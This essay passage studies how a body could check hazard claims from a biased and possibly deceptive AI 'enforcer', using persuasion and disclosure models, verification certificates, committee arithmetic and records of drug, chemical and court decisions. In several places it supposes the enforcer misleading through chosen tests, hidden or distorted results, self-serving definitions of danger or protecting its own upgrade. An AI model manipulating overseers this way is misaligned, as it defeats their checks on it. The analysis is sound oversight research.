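Sometimes the enforcer can offer no evidence for its claims. In the standard model of such advice, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, an adviser conveys less as its interests move away from the decider's. Suppose a technology's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the body wants controls exactly as strict as the danger, and the enforcer wants them stricter by 0.1. If the body believed exact figures, the enforcer would report a danger of 0.5 as 0.6. The body would learn to subtract 0.1, the enforcer would add a little more, and soon the body could learn nothing from the figures.

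A vaguer message can still be believable. Suppose the enforcer says only whether the danger is above or below 0.3, and the body responds with the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the enforcer would like controls of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower response and above 0.3 the higher one, so it gains nothing by lying. With these numbers, the enforcer can credibly use at most two messages. If it wanted controls at least 0.25 stricter than the body does, the body could learn nothing from its messages.

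In this model the adviser's bias hurts the adviser too, because it can't make the decider believe it. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, think that real experts are in a stronger position. Crawford and Sobel's adviser knows only one thing that the decider doesn't, so a decider who learned the adviser's ideal choice could work out her own. But a patient who learns which operation her surgeon would most like to perform still can't work out which one is best for her. Aybas and Callander represent the results of all possible actions as a random path. The adviser sees the whole path, while the decider knows only its starting point and general direction.

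Aybas and Callander found an equilibrium in which the adviser gets exactly what she would choose if she had full authority. The decider knows she is biased but accepts her recommendation because it reveals too little about the alternatives. For example, an enforcer might recommend a ban on all research into a family of viruses. The body suspects that a narrower ban would be enough, but it doesn't know which narrower bans would fail to cover the dangerous virus. Aybas and Callander remark that such acceptance is rational, although it may look like rubber-stamping with little thought.

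This is probably the best formal case for the rubber-stamp argument, since a body choosing how to regulate a new technology is in a complex environment. But the result holds only if the adviser's favourite outcome is better for the decider than the status quo. A body that thinks the broad ban might be worse than no ban has good reason to refuse it. The result also fails if the recommendation reveals enough about the alternatives.

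The body is in a much better position when it can verify the facts it is given. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed in 1981 that, under some conditions, an adviser who can prove what he knows ends up revealing everything. Suppose the body knows that the enforcer has run ten tests and could publish any of the results in a form that others can check. If it publishes only seven, all pointing to danger, the body can infer that the other three didn't. An enforcer whose hidden results were mildly reassuring would then want to publish them, to show that they weren't very reassuring. The same reasoning applies to the next worst case, and so on, until an enforcer that withholds results can expect the body to assume they are the ones least favourable to its claim.

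However, the body has to know how many tests the enforcer ran. Seven alarming results from ten tests are stronger evidence of danger than seven from seventy. The argument also requires that the enforcer have no innocent reason to stay silent, so it fails for secrets like the one Bostrom imagined Szilard keeping.

Another adviser can help with missing evidence. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) start from the result that a single biased expert withholds substantial information, and study a decider with two experts who may be biased in different directions. For instance, a listing body could hear from the firms that want to sell the technology. These firms would be as biased as the enforcer, but they would have a strong incentive to publish the tests it left out.

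An enforcer that reports every result honestly can still mislead the body by choosing what to test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report whatever he finds. The judge knows all this.

To apply the example to hazard claims, suppose that 30 per cent of the technologies under review are dangerous, and that the body lists a technology only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be dangerous. Without an investigation, it would list none. With a perfect one, it would list 30 per cent. An enforcer that wants as many listings as possible picks a test that every dangerous technology fails, along with a share *x* of the safe ones. When a technology fails, the probability that it is dangerous is

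0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The enforcer wants *x* to be as large as possible without taking this below 0.5. So it sets 0.7*x* equal to 0.3, which makes *x* 3/7, and the share of technologies that the body lists is

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

The body reasons correctly, yet it lists 60 per cent of technologies while knowing that 70 per cent are safe. In practice, the enforcer might produce this result by testing whether a microbe survives outside the laboratory, if all the dangerous microbes and three-sevenths of the harmless ones did.

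Half of the listed technologies are safe, and the investigation does not make the body's decisions more accurate. Out of every 100 technologies, the body lists all 30 dangerous ones and clears 40 safe ones, so it is right 70 per cent of the time, just as it would have been if it had listed nothing. The body's standard still limits how many technologies the enforcer can get listed. If the body required a 90 per cent probability of danger, the same calculation would give 0.3 / 0.9, and it would list only a third of technologies.

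Bodies worried about black balls would have much lower standards than that. Suppose that one technology in 1,000 is catastrophic and that the body lists any that has at least a 1% chance of being catastrophic. The enforcer could get it to list 100 of the 1,000, of which 99 would be safe. The body might reasonably accept those mistakes if a catastrophe were bad enough, but a better test would have kept most of the 99 off the list. This suggests that the body should choose the tests itself, or at least be able to order another one. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender can't distort or hide a result, but a deceptive enforcer might do either.

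### Why checking can be easier than finding

Few people could quickly find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 does. The two factors are a simple certificate, and it doesn't matter whether they came from a genius, a liar or a machine. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but extremely hard to find, though nobody has proved it.

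Mathematical proofs can work the same way. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An AI might need weeks and an original idea to find a proof, but the program needs neither to check it. The AI-found results on lattice cryptography in late 2026 came with proofs of this kind. People still have to read the statement being proved, because the program can't check whether it means what they think it means. For example, a proof that a large enough quantum computer could break a cipher doesn't show when anyone will build that computer.

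Other certificates are tests that someone can repeat:

| Hazard claim | What the body could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This cipher can be broken | Whether the enforcer can decrypt new messages that the body made | Who else can do it, and how soon |
| This software flaw opens a power station's controls | Whether the attack works on an isolated copy | Whether the real station matches the copy |
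| This poison is easy to make | Whether chemists in a secure laboratory can follow the method | Whether amateurs could |
| Terrorists will misuse this technique within ten years | Only parts of the argument | Most of the claim |

The cipher test is especially useful because the enforcer doesn't have to explain its method. A body could learn that the danger is real without learning how to cause it, which partly solves the problem of hazards that are too dangerous to explain. The body would have to keep its messages secure, since a capable enforcer might find it easier to steal the key than to break the cipher.

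A forecast of misuse has no such certificate. It depends on what people will want, what else they will have invented and how well the police will do their job, and nobody can test it with repeated trials. The body can check the enforcer's arithmetic and its claims about what the technique can do, but it has to judge the rest. Claims that something doesn't exist are also hard to check. An enforcer can test a vaccine and show that it fails, but it can't show by testing that no vaccine will ever work.

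A certificate can also be produced through questioning instead of being written in advance. In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks a much more powerful prover unpredictable questions and catches false answers with high probability. This idea also influenced proposals for AI debate. These methods work for precisely stated mathematical claims, and most hazard claims would need extensive translation into that form before anyone could apply the methods to them.

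A recent theorem gives a reason to think that a superior adviser's advantage is never complete. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers an AI that may decline to answer but never makes a false claim. The paper constructs a program that examines a record of the AI's workings. If the record ends with the AI concluding that some program always finishes, the constructed program runs that program and returns a different output. Otherwise it stops at once. If the AI never errs, the constructed program always finishes. But the AI can't correctly say so, because if the constructed program were given a record of that answer, it would run itself and have to return an output different from its own.

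People who trust the AI can therefore prove something that the AI itself can't assert. But the proof assumes that the AI is accurate, and a listing body's difficulty is that it doesn't know whether this is true. The theorem doesn't help anyone decide whether a virus is dangerous.

### What a shared adviser does to a committee

A listing body would presumably have several members, and a group can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose that five people judge a claim independently and that each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

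10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

Now suppose that all five committee members follow an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time. The committee is then also right 90 per cent of the time, which is an improvement. But it never catches the adviser's errors, and its five votes together are no more accurate than one.

The number of members who follow the adviser matters. The next table assumes that 90 per cent of the adviser's claims are true and that the remaining members judge each claim independently, with the same 70 per cent accuracy as before.

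| Members who follow the adviser | Committee right | False claims caught | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | 16% |
| One | 89% | 65% | 8% |
| Two | 91% | 34% | 3% |
| Three or more | 90% | 0% | 0% |

With two followers, the other three members can reject a claim only if they all agree. They reject about a third of the false claims and very few of the true ones, which makes the committee slightly more accurate than its adviser. With a third follower, the adviser always has a majority, and the committee no longer works as a check. An observer might not notice, because the committee's accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

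Adding members doesn't necessarily add independent judgements. Aghion and Tirole show that when several principals share the benefit of an investigation, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. For example, suppose the burden of effort rises with its square, and a single overseer would choose to learn the facts half the time. If five overseers each received a fifth of the benefit, and the agent's own effort stayed the same, the chance that at least one of them learned the facts would be about 32 per cent. Five overseers can do better than one if the burden stays small up to some level of effort and then rises very sharply, because each can do a little work before reaching that level.

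### When an imperfect check is worth having

A listing body will reject some true claims along with false ones, so it can do more harm than good. Let *f* be the share of the enforcer's claims that are false, *c* the share of false claims that the body rejects, and *w* the share of true claims that it rejects. Let *L* be the harm from a false listing and *K* the harm from a missed hazard.

Without a check, false listings cost *fL* per claim on average. With one, some false claims still get through, at a cost of *f*(1 − *c*)*L*, and the wrongly rejected true claims cost (1 − *f*)*wK*. The check is worth having if it lowers the total, which means that

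*f* · *c* · *L* > (1 − *f*) · *w* · *K*.

If the check itself costs money or time, the left side has to exceed the right by at least that amount.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and that the body catches 60 per cent of those but also rejects 2 per cent of the true ones. It prevents 30 false listings and misses 19 hazards. The check is worthwhile if 30*L* is more than 19*K*, which means that a missed hazard must do less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false listing. That isn't very encouraging, since a missed black ball would do far more harm than that.

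A body can do better by changing what counts as a reason to reject a claim. The next table compares this body with two others facing the same 1,000 claims. One lists a hazard only if the claim has a certificate, as half of the true claims do. The other accepts every claim unless it finds a definite error, such as a test that fails when repeated. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the results depend on *w*.

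| Body's rule | False claims caught | True claims rejected | Worth having if *K* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use overall judgement | 60% | 2% | 1.6*L* |
| List only certified hazards | 100% | 50% | 0.1*L* |
| Reject only for a definite error | 20% | 0.1% | 10.5*L* |

The certificate rule catches every false claim but performs worst of the three, because many real dangers have no certificate. The third body catches the fewest false claims but is still worth having when a missed hazard is ten times as bad as a false listing. These results suggest using certificates to accept claims quickly, without treating a missing certificate as proof that a claim is false.

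Even the third rule fails if *K* is extremely large. If a missed hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as a false listing, a body that catches 20 per cent of false claims must reject no more than about one true claim in 95,000. No human institution is likely to be that careful. The body could instead reduce *K* by keeping a technology under a temporary ban while another team repeats the tests. Wrongly doubting a true claim would then lead only to some extra work, unless the second team made the same mistake.

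The calculation also takes *f* as fixed, although an enforcer that wants more bans might make more false claims if nobody checked them. Suppose it would make 200 false claims alongside the 950 true ones without a check, but only 50 if the body from the first row of the table checked its claims. The check then prevents 180 false listings, 30 by catching them and 150 by discouraging them, but still misses 19 hazards. It is worthwhile if a missed hazard does less than about 9.5 times as much harm as a false listing.

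## The record of bodies that list hazards on expert advice

Several institutions do roughly what a listing body would do. Experts tell them that a drug or chemical is dangerous, and they decide whether to put it on a list with legal force. Most voting members know far less about the hazard than the experts do. These bodies refuse more often than the rubber-stamp argument suggests, though usually for reasons that have little to do with whether the experts are right.

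### The United Nations drug lists

Most countries' drug laws are built on two treaties, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971. Each sorts drugs into four schedules, or lists, with different levels of control. When someone proposes a change, a committee of medical experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member governments, then decides. Under the 1961 treaty a simple majority is enough, so 27 governments can create legal duties for about 180, as *Scheduling medicines as controlled substances* (2020) points out. The 1971 treaty requires two-thirds, or 36 votes.

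The 1971 treaty separates facts from values much as a defender of the listing body would want. WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the commission also considers economic, social, legal and administrative factors, and only the commission can add a drug. For example, WHO might settle how addictive a sedative is and how useful hospitals find it, and the commission would then decide whether preventing addiction is worth the trouble that controls would cause those hospitals.

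The 1961 treaty works in a similar way. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) says the commission should accept WHO's science and may refuse its advice only on social or administrative grounds. But neither treaty defines those grounds, so a government can present almost any objection as social or administrative.

The commission almost always accepts WHO's advice on newly invented street drugs. In March 2020 it accepted every recommendation from the latest WHO review, putting twelve substances under control (WHO, 2020). It accepted WHO's full set again in 2025. In March 2026 it put two opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid under control on WHO's advice (WHO, 2026). None of the three has a recognised medical use, and almost nobody has a lawful interest in selling them. We can't tell from these sessions whether the commission would have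 caught a false claim, because its members had little reason to look for one.

The commission handled cannabis differently. In January 2019 WHO sent it eight recommendations about the drug, including one to take cannabis out of Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty, which is for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation* (2020) reported that WHO's experts had found no sign that cannabis was particularly liable to cause harm like that of the other drugs in that schedule. Members put off the vote so that they could clarify WHO's reasoning and the consequences of following it, according to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (2020).

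Over 600 experts from more than 100 countries attended meetings on the World Health Organization's cannabis recommendations, according to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020). On 2 December 2020 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs followed WHO's advice to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. It rejected WHO's other recommendations, so it accepted one in eight overall. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, subject to all of that schedule's controls.

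If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have tied and the change would have failed. A vote that close suggests the members were not approving changes automatically. But both sides had the same scientific advice, which they were expected to accept under the treaty, so they presumably disagreed about something else, such as what the vote would mean for their own drug laws.

### Dronabinol, ketamine and khat

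The politics are easier to see in the case of dronabinol, a medicinal form of THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis. In 2006 WHO's experts advised moving it to a less strict schedule of the 1971 treaty, chiefly because it relieves nausea in patients with cancer or AIDS. According to Hallam and colleagues, American officials feared that this would "send the wrong signal" about cannabis. At the commission's 2007 meeting, the United States argued that the medical evidence was too thin and suggested not holding a vote. The chair had the impression of "a lot of nodding" in the room and agreed.

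The Netherlands forced a vote in 2014, and only nine governments supported the change. Several governments praised WHO's experts but criticised their data as out of date. Hallam and colleagues, who want drug policy to give more weight to health, object that the commission is not entitled to reject the science. They seem to be right about the treaty. However, the same rule would prevent a listing body from rejecting a false hazard claim. If the law requires a body to accept its adviser's findings in place of its own judgement (preemption), any ability it shows to tell true hazard claims from false ones must come from another source.

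The commission's members have also disagreed about how far the word "determinative" binds them. Ketamine is a cheap anaesthetic, often the only one available in poor countries, and some people take it for pleasure. In March 2014 China proposed putting it in Schedule I of the 1971 treaty. WHO's experts had advised against controlling it in 2006 and 2012, and they did so again. They had warned that controls would cut access to emergency surgery.

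UN documents disagree on whether the commission could list ketamine anyway. According to the official commentary on the treaty, which the UN published in 1976, the commission has no authority to control a substance if WHO finds that it lacks the dangerous properties described in the treaty. The United Nations' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015) concluded that the commission does have this authority, because WHO settles only the medical and scientific facts, while the treaty requires the commission to weigh other factors as well and gives it the final decision. The opinion added that the commission had rejected WHO's advice to list certain drugs in the 1980s, so it had evidently not felt bound by that advice.

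GDPO, a drug policy research group, called the opinion fundamentally flawed in *The ketamine controversy, continued* (2015). In GDPO's reading, WHO decides whether a drug is harmful enough to be eligible for control, and the commission may consider other factors only after that. GDPO also pointed out that the commission had never used the 1971 treaty to list a drug against WHO's advice. China scaled its proposal down to Schedule IV, the least strict, and then asked to cancel the vote when it became clear that the proposal lacked support.

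A listing body would face the same choice of rules. Under the commentary's rule, it could not ban anything that the enforcer called safe. That would prevent people from banning a harmless technology in a panic, but it would also let a dishonest enforcer protect a dangerous one, perhaps an upgrade to itself. The lawyers' rule avoids this problem but would let governments ban things for reasons unrelated to danger.

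The International Narcotics Control Board, another UN body, resembles the enforcer more than WHO does because it monitors compliance with the drug treaties. It repeatedly urged governments to control ketamine under their own laws, although WHO's experts had advised against international control. It did the same with khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant. Hallam and colleagues argue that the board was creating a parallel system of controls. This is only one organisation, but it is some evidence for the worry that a body that enforces a list will want to add to it.

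The British government also disagreed with its advisers about khat. In January 2013 they reported that the evidence of harm was insufficient to justify a ban. Six months later the home secretary, Theresa May, decided to ban khat, saying that the advisers might have underestimated the risks. She also argued that Britain could become a hub for smugglers because most EU countries had already banned it. The smuggling argument might be good even if khat is harmless, and pharmacologists have no special authority on it. The government had said "our advisers will advise us, and we will decide" in 2009, when it refused to move ecstasy to a less serious category.

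The treaties also allow temporary controls while WHO investigates, a power that a listing body would want when it is in doubt. According to Hallam and colleagues, governments seriously considered using it only once before 2014, for a painkiller in 1981, and decided against it. In 2014 Britain invoked it for mephedrone, a stimulant. Hallam and colleagues are wary of temporary controls because they come before the scientific review.

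### Coca leaf and pressure on the advisers

Governments can also influence the advice before it reaches the commission. The coca leaf, which contains less than 1 per cent cocaine, has been in Schedule I of the 1961 treaty from the start. In *The World Health Organization coca review*, Jelsma (2026) describes a WHO project that concluded in 1995 that traditional coca use appeared to have no negative health effects. WHO never published the study, because the United States threatened to cut its funding.

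In June 2023 Bolivia asked WHO to review the coca leaf again. Four teams of academics spent more than a year reviewing the scientific literature, according to WOLA, an advocacy group in Washington, and found no evidence that using the leaf causes significant harm to public health. WHO's fourteen-member expert committee considered their report in October 2025. It accepted that chewing the leaf or drinking coca tea did not appear to pose significant public health risks, but recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I, mainly because cocaine is easy to extract from it. The committee also cited the rapid growth of the cocaine market.

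The Transnational Institute's *Coca review denouement* (2026) disputes this reasoning, arguing that other articles of the drug treaties would still restrict coca growing and cocaine production if the leaf came off the list. The institute estimates that a smuggler would need about 700,000 coca tea bags to extract one kilogram of cocaine, at a cost far above the drug's wholesale price. It also suspects that the committee was swayed by governments' warnings, such as the United States' claim that delisting would "only reward the narcoterrorists".

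The institute has campaigned for years to change coca's status, and its evidence of political pressure in 2025 is circumstantial. According to the CND Blog, a WHO official told a meeting that the committee works by consensus and that nobody had dissented over coca. The academics asked what the leaf does to people who use it, while the committee asked what criminals would do if controls on it were looser. The committee's conclusion was therefore a forecast of misuse, the kind of claim outsiders find hardest to check. Even so, the committee could have explained how delisting would lead to more cocaine, and the institute says it never did.

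In March 2026 the coca leaf stayed on the list without a vote because WHO had recommended no change. The 53 governments could only discuss the advice. A listing body with this procedure would have trouble removing mistaken bans, since the enforcer could keep any ban in place by recommending no change. Regular votes on whether to renew each ban would at least let the members decide.

### American drug law and the marijuana hearing

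American law binds the decision-maker more tightly to expert findings. Under section 811(b) of title 21 of the US Code, the attorney general must ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation before starting proceedings to list or delist a drug. The department's recommendations are binding on scientific and medical matters, and if it recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the attorney general may not control it.

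The attorney general normally leaves these decisions to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which also enforces the drug laws. Here the enforcer receives the expert advice, whereas an AI enforcer would give it. Under a neighbouring provision, the health department's recommendation binds the American representative at the UN commission in Vienna on proposals to change the lists of the 1971 treaty, according to the Federal Register.

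In August 2023 the US health department recommended moving marijuana from Schedule I, which is for drugs with no accepted medical use, to the less strict Schedule III. In 2016 the government had kept it in Schedule I with the department's support. More research had appeared since, but the department had also changed its test. The DEA's old test for accepted medical use had five parts and required well-controlled studies showing that a drug works. The new test is whether licensed practitioners have widespread experience of using the drug under state law, and whether some credible science supports at least one of the uses.

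The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, endorsed the new test in an April 2024 opinion. It also concluded that, under section 811(b), the health department's scientific and medical findings bind the DEA until it begins formal rulemaking. After that, the DEA must give the findings "significant deference" but can depart from them, and it does not have to adopt the schedule that the department recommends. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the law also provides for a public hearing, which would be largely pointless if no testimony could affect the findings.

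Marijuana's status is partly settled. In April 2026, following an executive order from President Trump, the Justice Department (2026) moved marijuana products that are FDA-approved or covered by a state medical licence to Schedule III. The broader rescheduling proposal went to a hearing, and the DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page lists eleven days of transcripts. In October the judge refused to take more testimony but allowed new briefs about a federal watchdog's report of "gaps" in how the government evaluates drugs (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*). By 6 November the parties had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

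A DEA lawyer told the judge that opponents could not use the hearing to challenge the health regulators' new standard for medical use, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*. If the lawyer is right, opponents can dispute whether marijuana meets the standard but not whether the standard is any good. This bears directly on the rubber-stamp argument, because an AI enforcer that could choose its own definition of "dangerous" without challenge would have little need to lie about the facts.

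### Two chemical treaties with different voting rules

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers chemicals that last for years in the environment, travel long distances and build up in living things. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts screens each proposed chemical for these properties. It then assesses the risk and, in a separate step, the costs and benefits of controlling the chemical. Member states make the final decision, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a three-quarters majority.

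The treaty began with twelve chemicals, and by 2025 its members had added 25 more on the committee's advice. They added three of these at their spring 2025 meeting: the pesticide chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (used in metalworking and plastics) and a group of long-chain fluorinated acids. Members have therefore agreed with the committee close to 100 per cent of the time. States that dislike a listing usually bargain for exemptions, such as permission to keep using a chemical in spare parts, instead of trying to block it.

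The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 is milder. Listing a chemical gives importing countries information about it and a chance to refuse shipments, but doesn't ban it. The treaty also has a review committee of 31 government-appointed experts. However, the member states can list a chemical only by consensus, so a single objection can block a listing.

That rule has kept chrysotile (white asbestos) off the list since members first considered it in 2006. WHO's cancer agency classifies every form of asbestos as a cause of cancer, and the other five forms are already on the list. A few states, including the producers Russia and Kazakhstan, have repeatedly objected to listing chrysotile. At the 2025 meeting, members listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and fenthion, but again failed to agree on chrysotile.

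Canada's behaviour suggests that some of the objections were meant to protect industry. It opposed the listing in 2011, when Quebec still hoped to revive its asbestos industry. In 2012 a new Quebec government withdrew its support for a mine, and Canada soon dropped its opposition, although the evidence about asbestos had barely changed.

Many of the same governments belong to both treaties, and the experts do similar work. The voting rule probably explains much of the difference in agreement rates, because the stricter treaty has the higher rate. If objections came mainly from doubts about the science, we would expect members to be more cautious about a ban than about a requirement to share information. The voting rule may not explain the whole difference, because the chemicals also differ, and industry had already given up some of those on the Stockholm list.

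### Automatic listing in California

California gave itself little discretion over part of its list of hazardous chemicals. Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. State-appointed scientists choose some of the chemicals. Others are listed because an outside body, such as WHO's cancer agency, has identified them as carcinogens. For these, the state checks that the outside finding meets the legal criteria but does not reconsider the science.

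In March 2015 the cancer agency classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. California's environmental health office had also concluded, in earlier reviews of drinking water, that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, but it listed the chemical in July 2017 because the law required it to.

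The disagreement arose partly because the bodies were answering different questions. The cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators usually ask whether it is likely to do so at the doses people encounter. A listing rule that treats the two questions as the same will put warnings on products that pose little risk.

Monsanto, which made glyphosate, argued that California had unlawfully handed its power to a foreign organisation, but a state appeals court rejected that argument in 2018. In a separate federal case, farm groups and manufacturers challenged the warning instead of the listing. In November 2023 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that California could not make companies print the warning. The majority held that forcing companies to repeat a disputed scientific claim would violate their freedom of speech. The ruling left glyphosate on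 the list but blocked the warning, which was the purpose of listing it.

The judges only had to see that most of the other agencies disagreed with the one California had followed, which they could do without working out whether glyphosate causes cancer. Comparing agencies in this way is one of Grundmann's checks for people without expertise.

### Refusing a claim and recognising a false one

These bodies clearly can reject their advisers' recommendations. But the rejections are evidence against the rubber-stamp argument only if they depended in some way on whether the advice was correct. Most depended on that only partly or not at all.

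| Decision | Expert advice | Main reasons for departing from it | Did the reasons concern the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dronabinol, 2007 | Loosen controls | The signal about cannabis, and doubts about the medical evidence | Partly |
| Khat in Britain, 2013 | No ban | Smuggling, and the possibility that advisers had underestimated the risk | Partly |
| Chrysotile, 2006 to 2025 | List it | Largely the interests of producers | Mostly not |
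| Glyphosate warning, 2023 | Probably carcinogenic | Free speech, and disagreement among agencies | Partly |

Suppose experts send a body 200 hazard claims, 20 of them false. Fifty of the claims threaten an industry with powerful allies, and false claims are as common among these 50 as among the other 150. The body rejects all 50 and accepts the rest, so it rejects 45 true claims and 5 false ones. Its agreement rate is 75 per cent, but its discrimination is zero because it has accepted the same share of true and false claims. One claim in ten on the final list is false, the same proportion as in the claims the experts sent.

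This body accepts expert advice about danger without real scrutiny, even though it looks independent. It also leaves 45 real hazards off the list.

Political refusals still have some value. A government that rejects a ban because it would ruin farmers may be making a legitimate judgement about costs, and weighing costs is part of a listing body's job. But governments often present such judgements as doubts about the evidence, as several did over dronabinol. This would be harder if the body had to vote separately on the danger and on the cost of a ban. The expert committee under the Stockholm Convention already treats these as separate steps.

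Ketamine is probably the best example of a body turning down a hazard claim for good reasons. The claim came from China, which had real evidence of abuse. WHO's experts examined the drug and disagreed that it needed controls, and more than 80 organisations, including many associations of anaesthetists and palliative care specialists, endorsed a fact sheet opposing the proposal. The commission's members needed a second group of experts with no stake in China's proposal, and people who could tell them what would happen in operating theatres, but they didn't need to be the best pharmacologists themselves. Even here, the argument was more about the harm controls would do than about whether the danger was real.

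A body that lists hazards on an AI enforcer's advice might have no such second group. The advisers in all these cases are human, and there are many of them, so a diplomat who doubts WHO can call a health ministry or a university. The gap in knowledge between diplomats and these advisers is also much smaller than the gap between people and a superintelligent enforcer. The hazards are mostly familiar too. Opioids and asbestos have killed people whom doctors could examine and count, whereas an enforcer's proposed bans would cover technologies that had not yet hurt anyone.

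Governments also have power over these advisers that they might not have over an enforcer. WHO's drug committee once went six years without its regular meetings because it lacked money. Britain dismissed the chair of its drugs council, David Nutt, over his views on the relative safety of ecstasy and cannabis. Such treatment worsens the advice, but it shows that these experts could never dominate the people they advised. They also had no power to close a laboratory that might prove them wrong.

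## Courts and politicians facing expert agencies and central banks

American regulatory agencies can declare a substance dangerous and restrict it themselves, so they resemble an AI enforcer more than WHO's drug experts do. Judges, most of whom have no scientific training, decide whether the restrictions stand. Politicians face a similar gap in knowledge when they oversee central banks, but they have mostly set a goal and left individual decisions to the banks.

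### Lead in petrol

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict any additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in high doses, or that cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. The argument was over how much of that airborne lead reached people's blood, since people also absorbed lead from food, and some small children absorbed it from old paint.

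The EPA's early evidence drew criticism from inside the government as well as from industry. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011), the White House's science director wrote that no one could establish a correlation between lead in the air and lead in blood. The EPA tried to calculate a safe level of lead in the air, but gave up because its equation ignored how much people's diets vary. Its final case combined many imperfect studies. One found no relationship between lead in the air and lead in blood across seven cities, although within the same city, people in the centre had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. In another, women living less than four metres from a busy road had about a third more lead in their blood than those living further back.

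Petrol refiners and makers of lead additives sued. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges who first heard the case thought the EPA had made clear errors of judgement, and they struck down its rule. All nine of the court's judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, held that the EPA could act on a significant risk without proving harm, just as a town can be endangered by a hurricane that never arrives. He then went through the studies one by one. In one, volunteer prisoners breathed heavily leaded air for 18 weeks, and the lead in their blood almost doubled. The companies objected that it had not reached the level doctors then treated as a warning sign. Wright replied that they were faulting the researchers for stopping before anyone was poisoned.

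Two judges who voted with Wright disagreed about whether judges should read such studies. David Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence, because judges on either side of a case could make plausible but oversimplified arguments. He wanted courts to check the agency's procedure instead, making it disclose its evidence, show when it received each piece and let others comment, so that scientists and the public could find mistakes. He accepted that a court might sometimes find a technical decision irrational, but thought judges should be more reluctant to do so the less they understood.

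Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. He argued that judges already learned enough chemistry or engineering to decide patent cases and could do the same here. They needed to understand the subject well enough to see whether the agency's answer was reasonable, but did not have to choose the best scientific answer themselves. "Better no judicial review at all than a charade", he wrote, meaning a review in which a court approves a decision without really examining it. His warning is close to the rubber-stamp argument, but he concluded that judges should study harder.

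In practice the court did roughly what Leventhal recommended. Wright read the science closely and asked whether the EPA had good reasons for trusting some studies over others. The dissenters read the same record and saw large gaps in the EPA's reasoning.

The EPA turned out to be right. In 1983 Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that average blood lead in the United States had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in the use of leaded petrol. Four of the nine judges would have blocked or delayed a rule based on a true hazard claim. The case shows that intelligent non-experts can follow a technical dispute in detail and still disagree about who won it. It doesn't show that Leventhal's method was the better one, because a court that approved every rule would also have been right about lead.

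Both methods would be harder to use against an AI enforcer. Bazelon's depends on outside scientists who can spot mistakes once the evidence is public, and Leventhal's depends on a diligent reader being able to learn some of what the experts know in a few months. A listing body could learn what a blood-lead study can and can't prove, but it might not be able to learn the physics behind a weapon that only the enforcer understands.

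### Most deferential where judges know least

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled out part of Bazelon's approach, holding that courts generally can't make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. A milder version survived in the requirements that an agency disclose the data behind a rule and answer all significant comments on it. Leventhal was the principal author of these requirements, according to the D.C. Bar. A listing body could impose both requirements on an enforcer without knowing any science, though it would need help to judge the answers.

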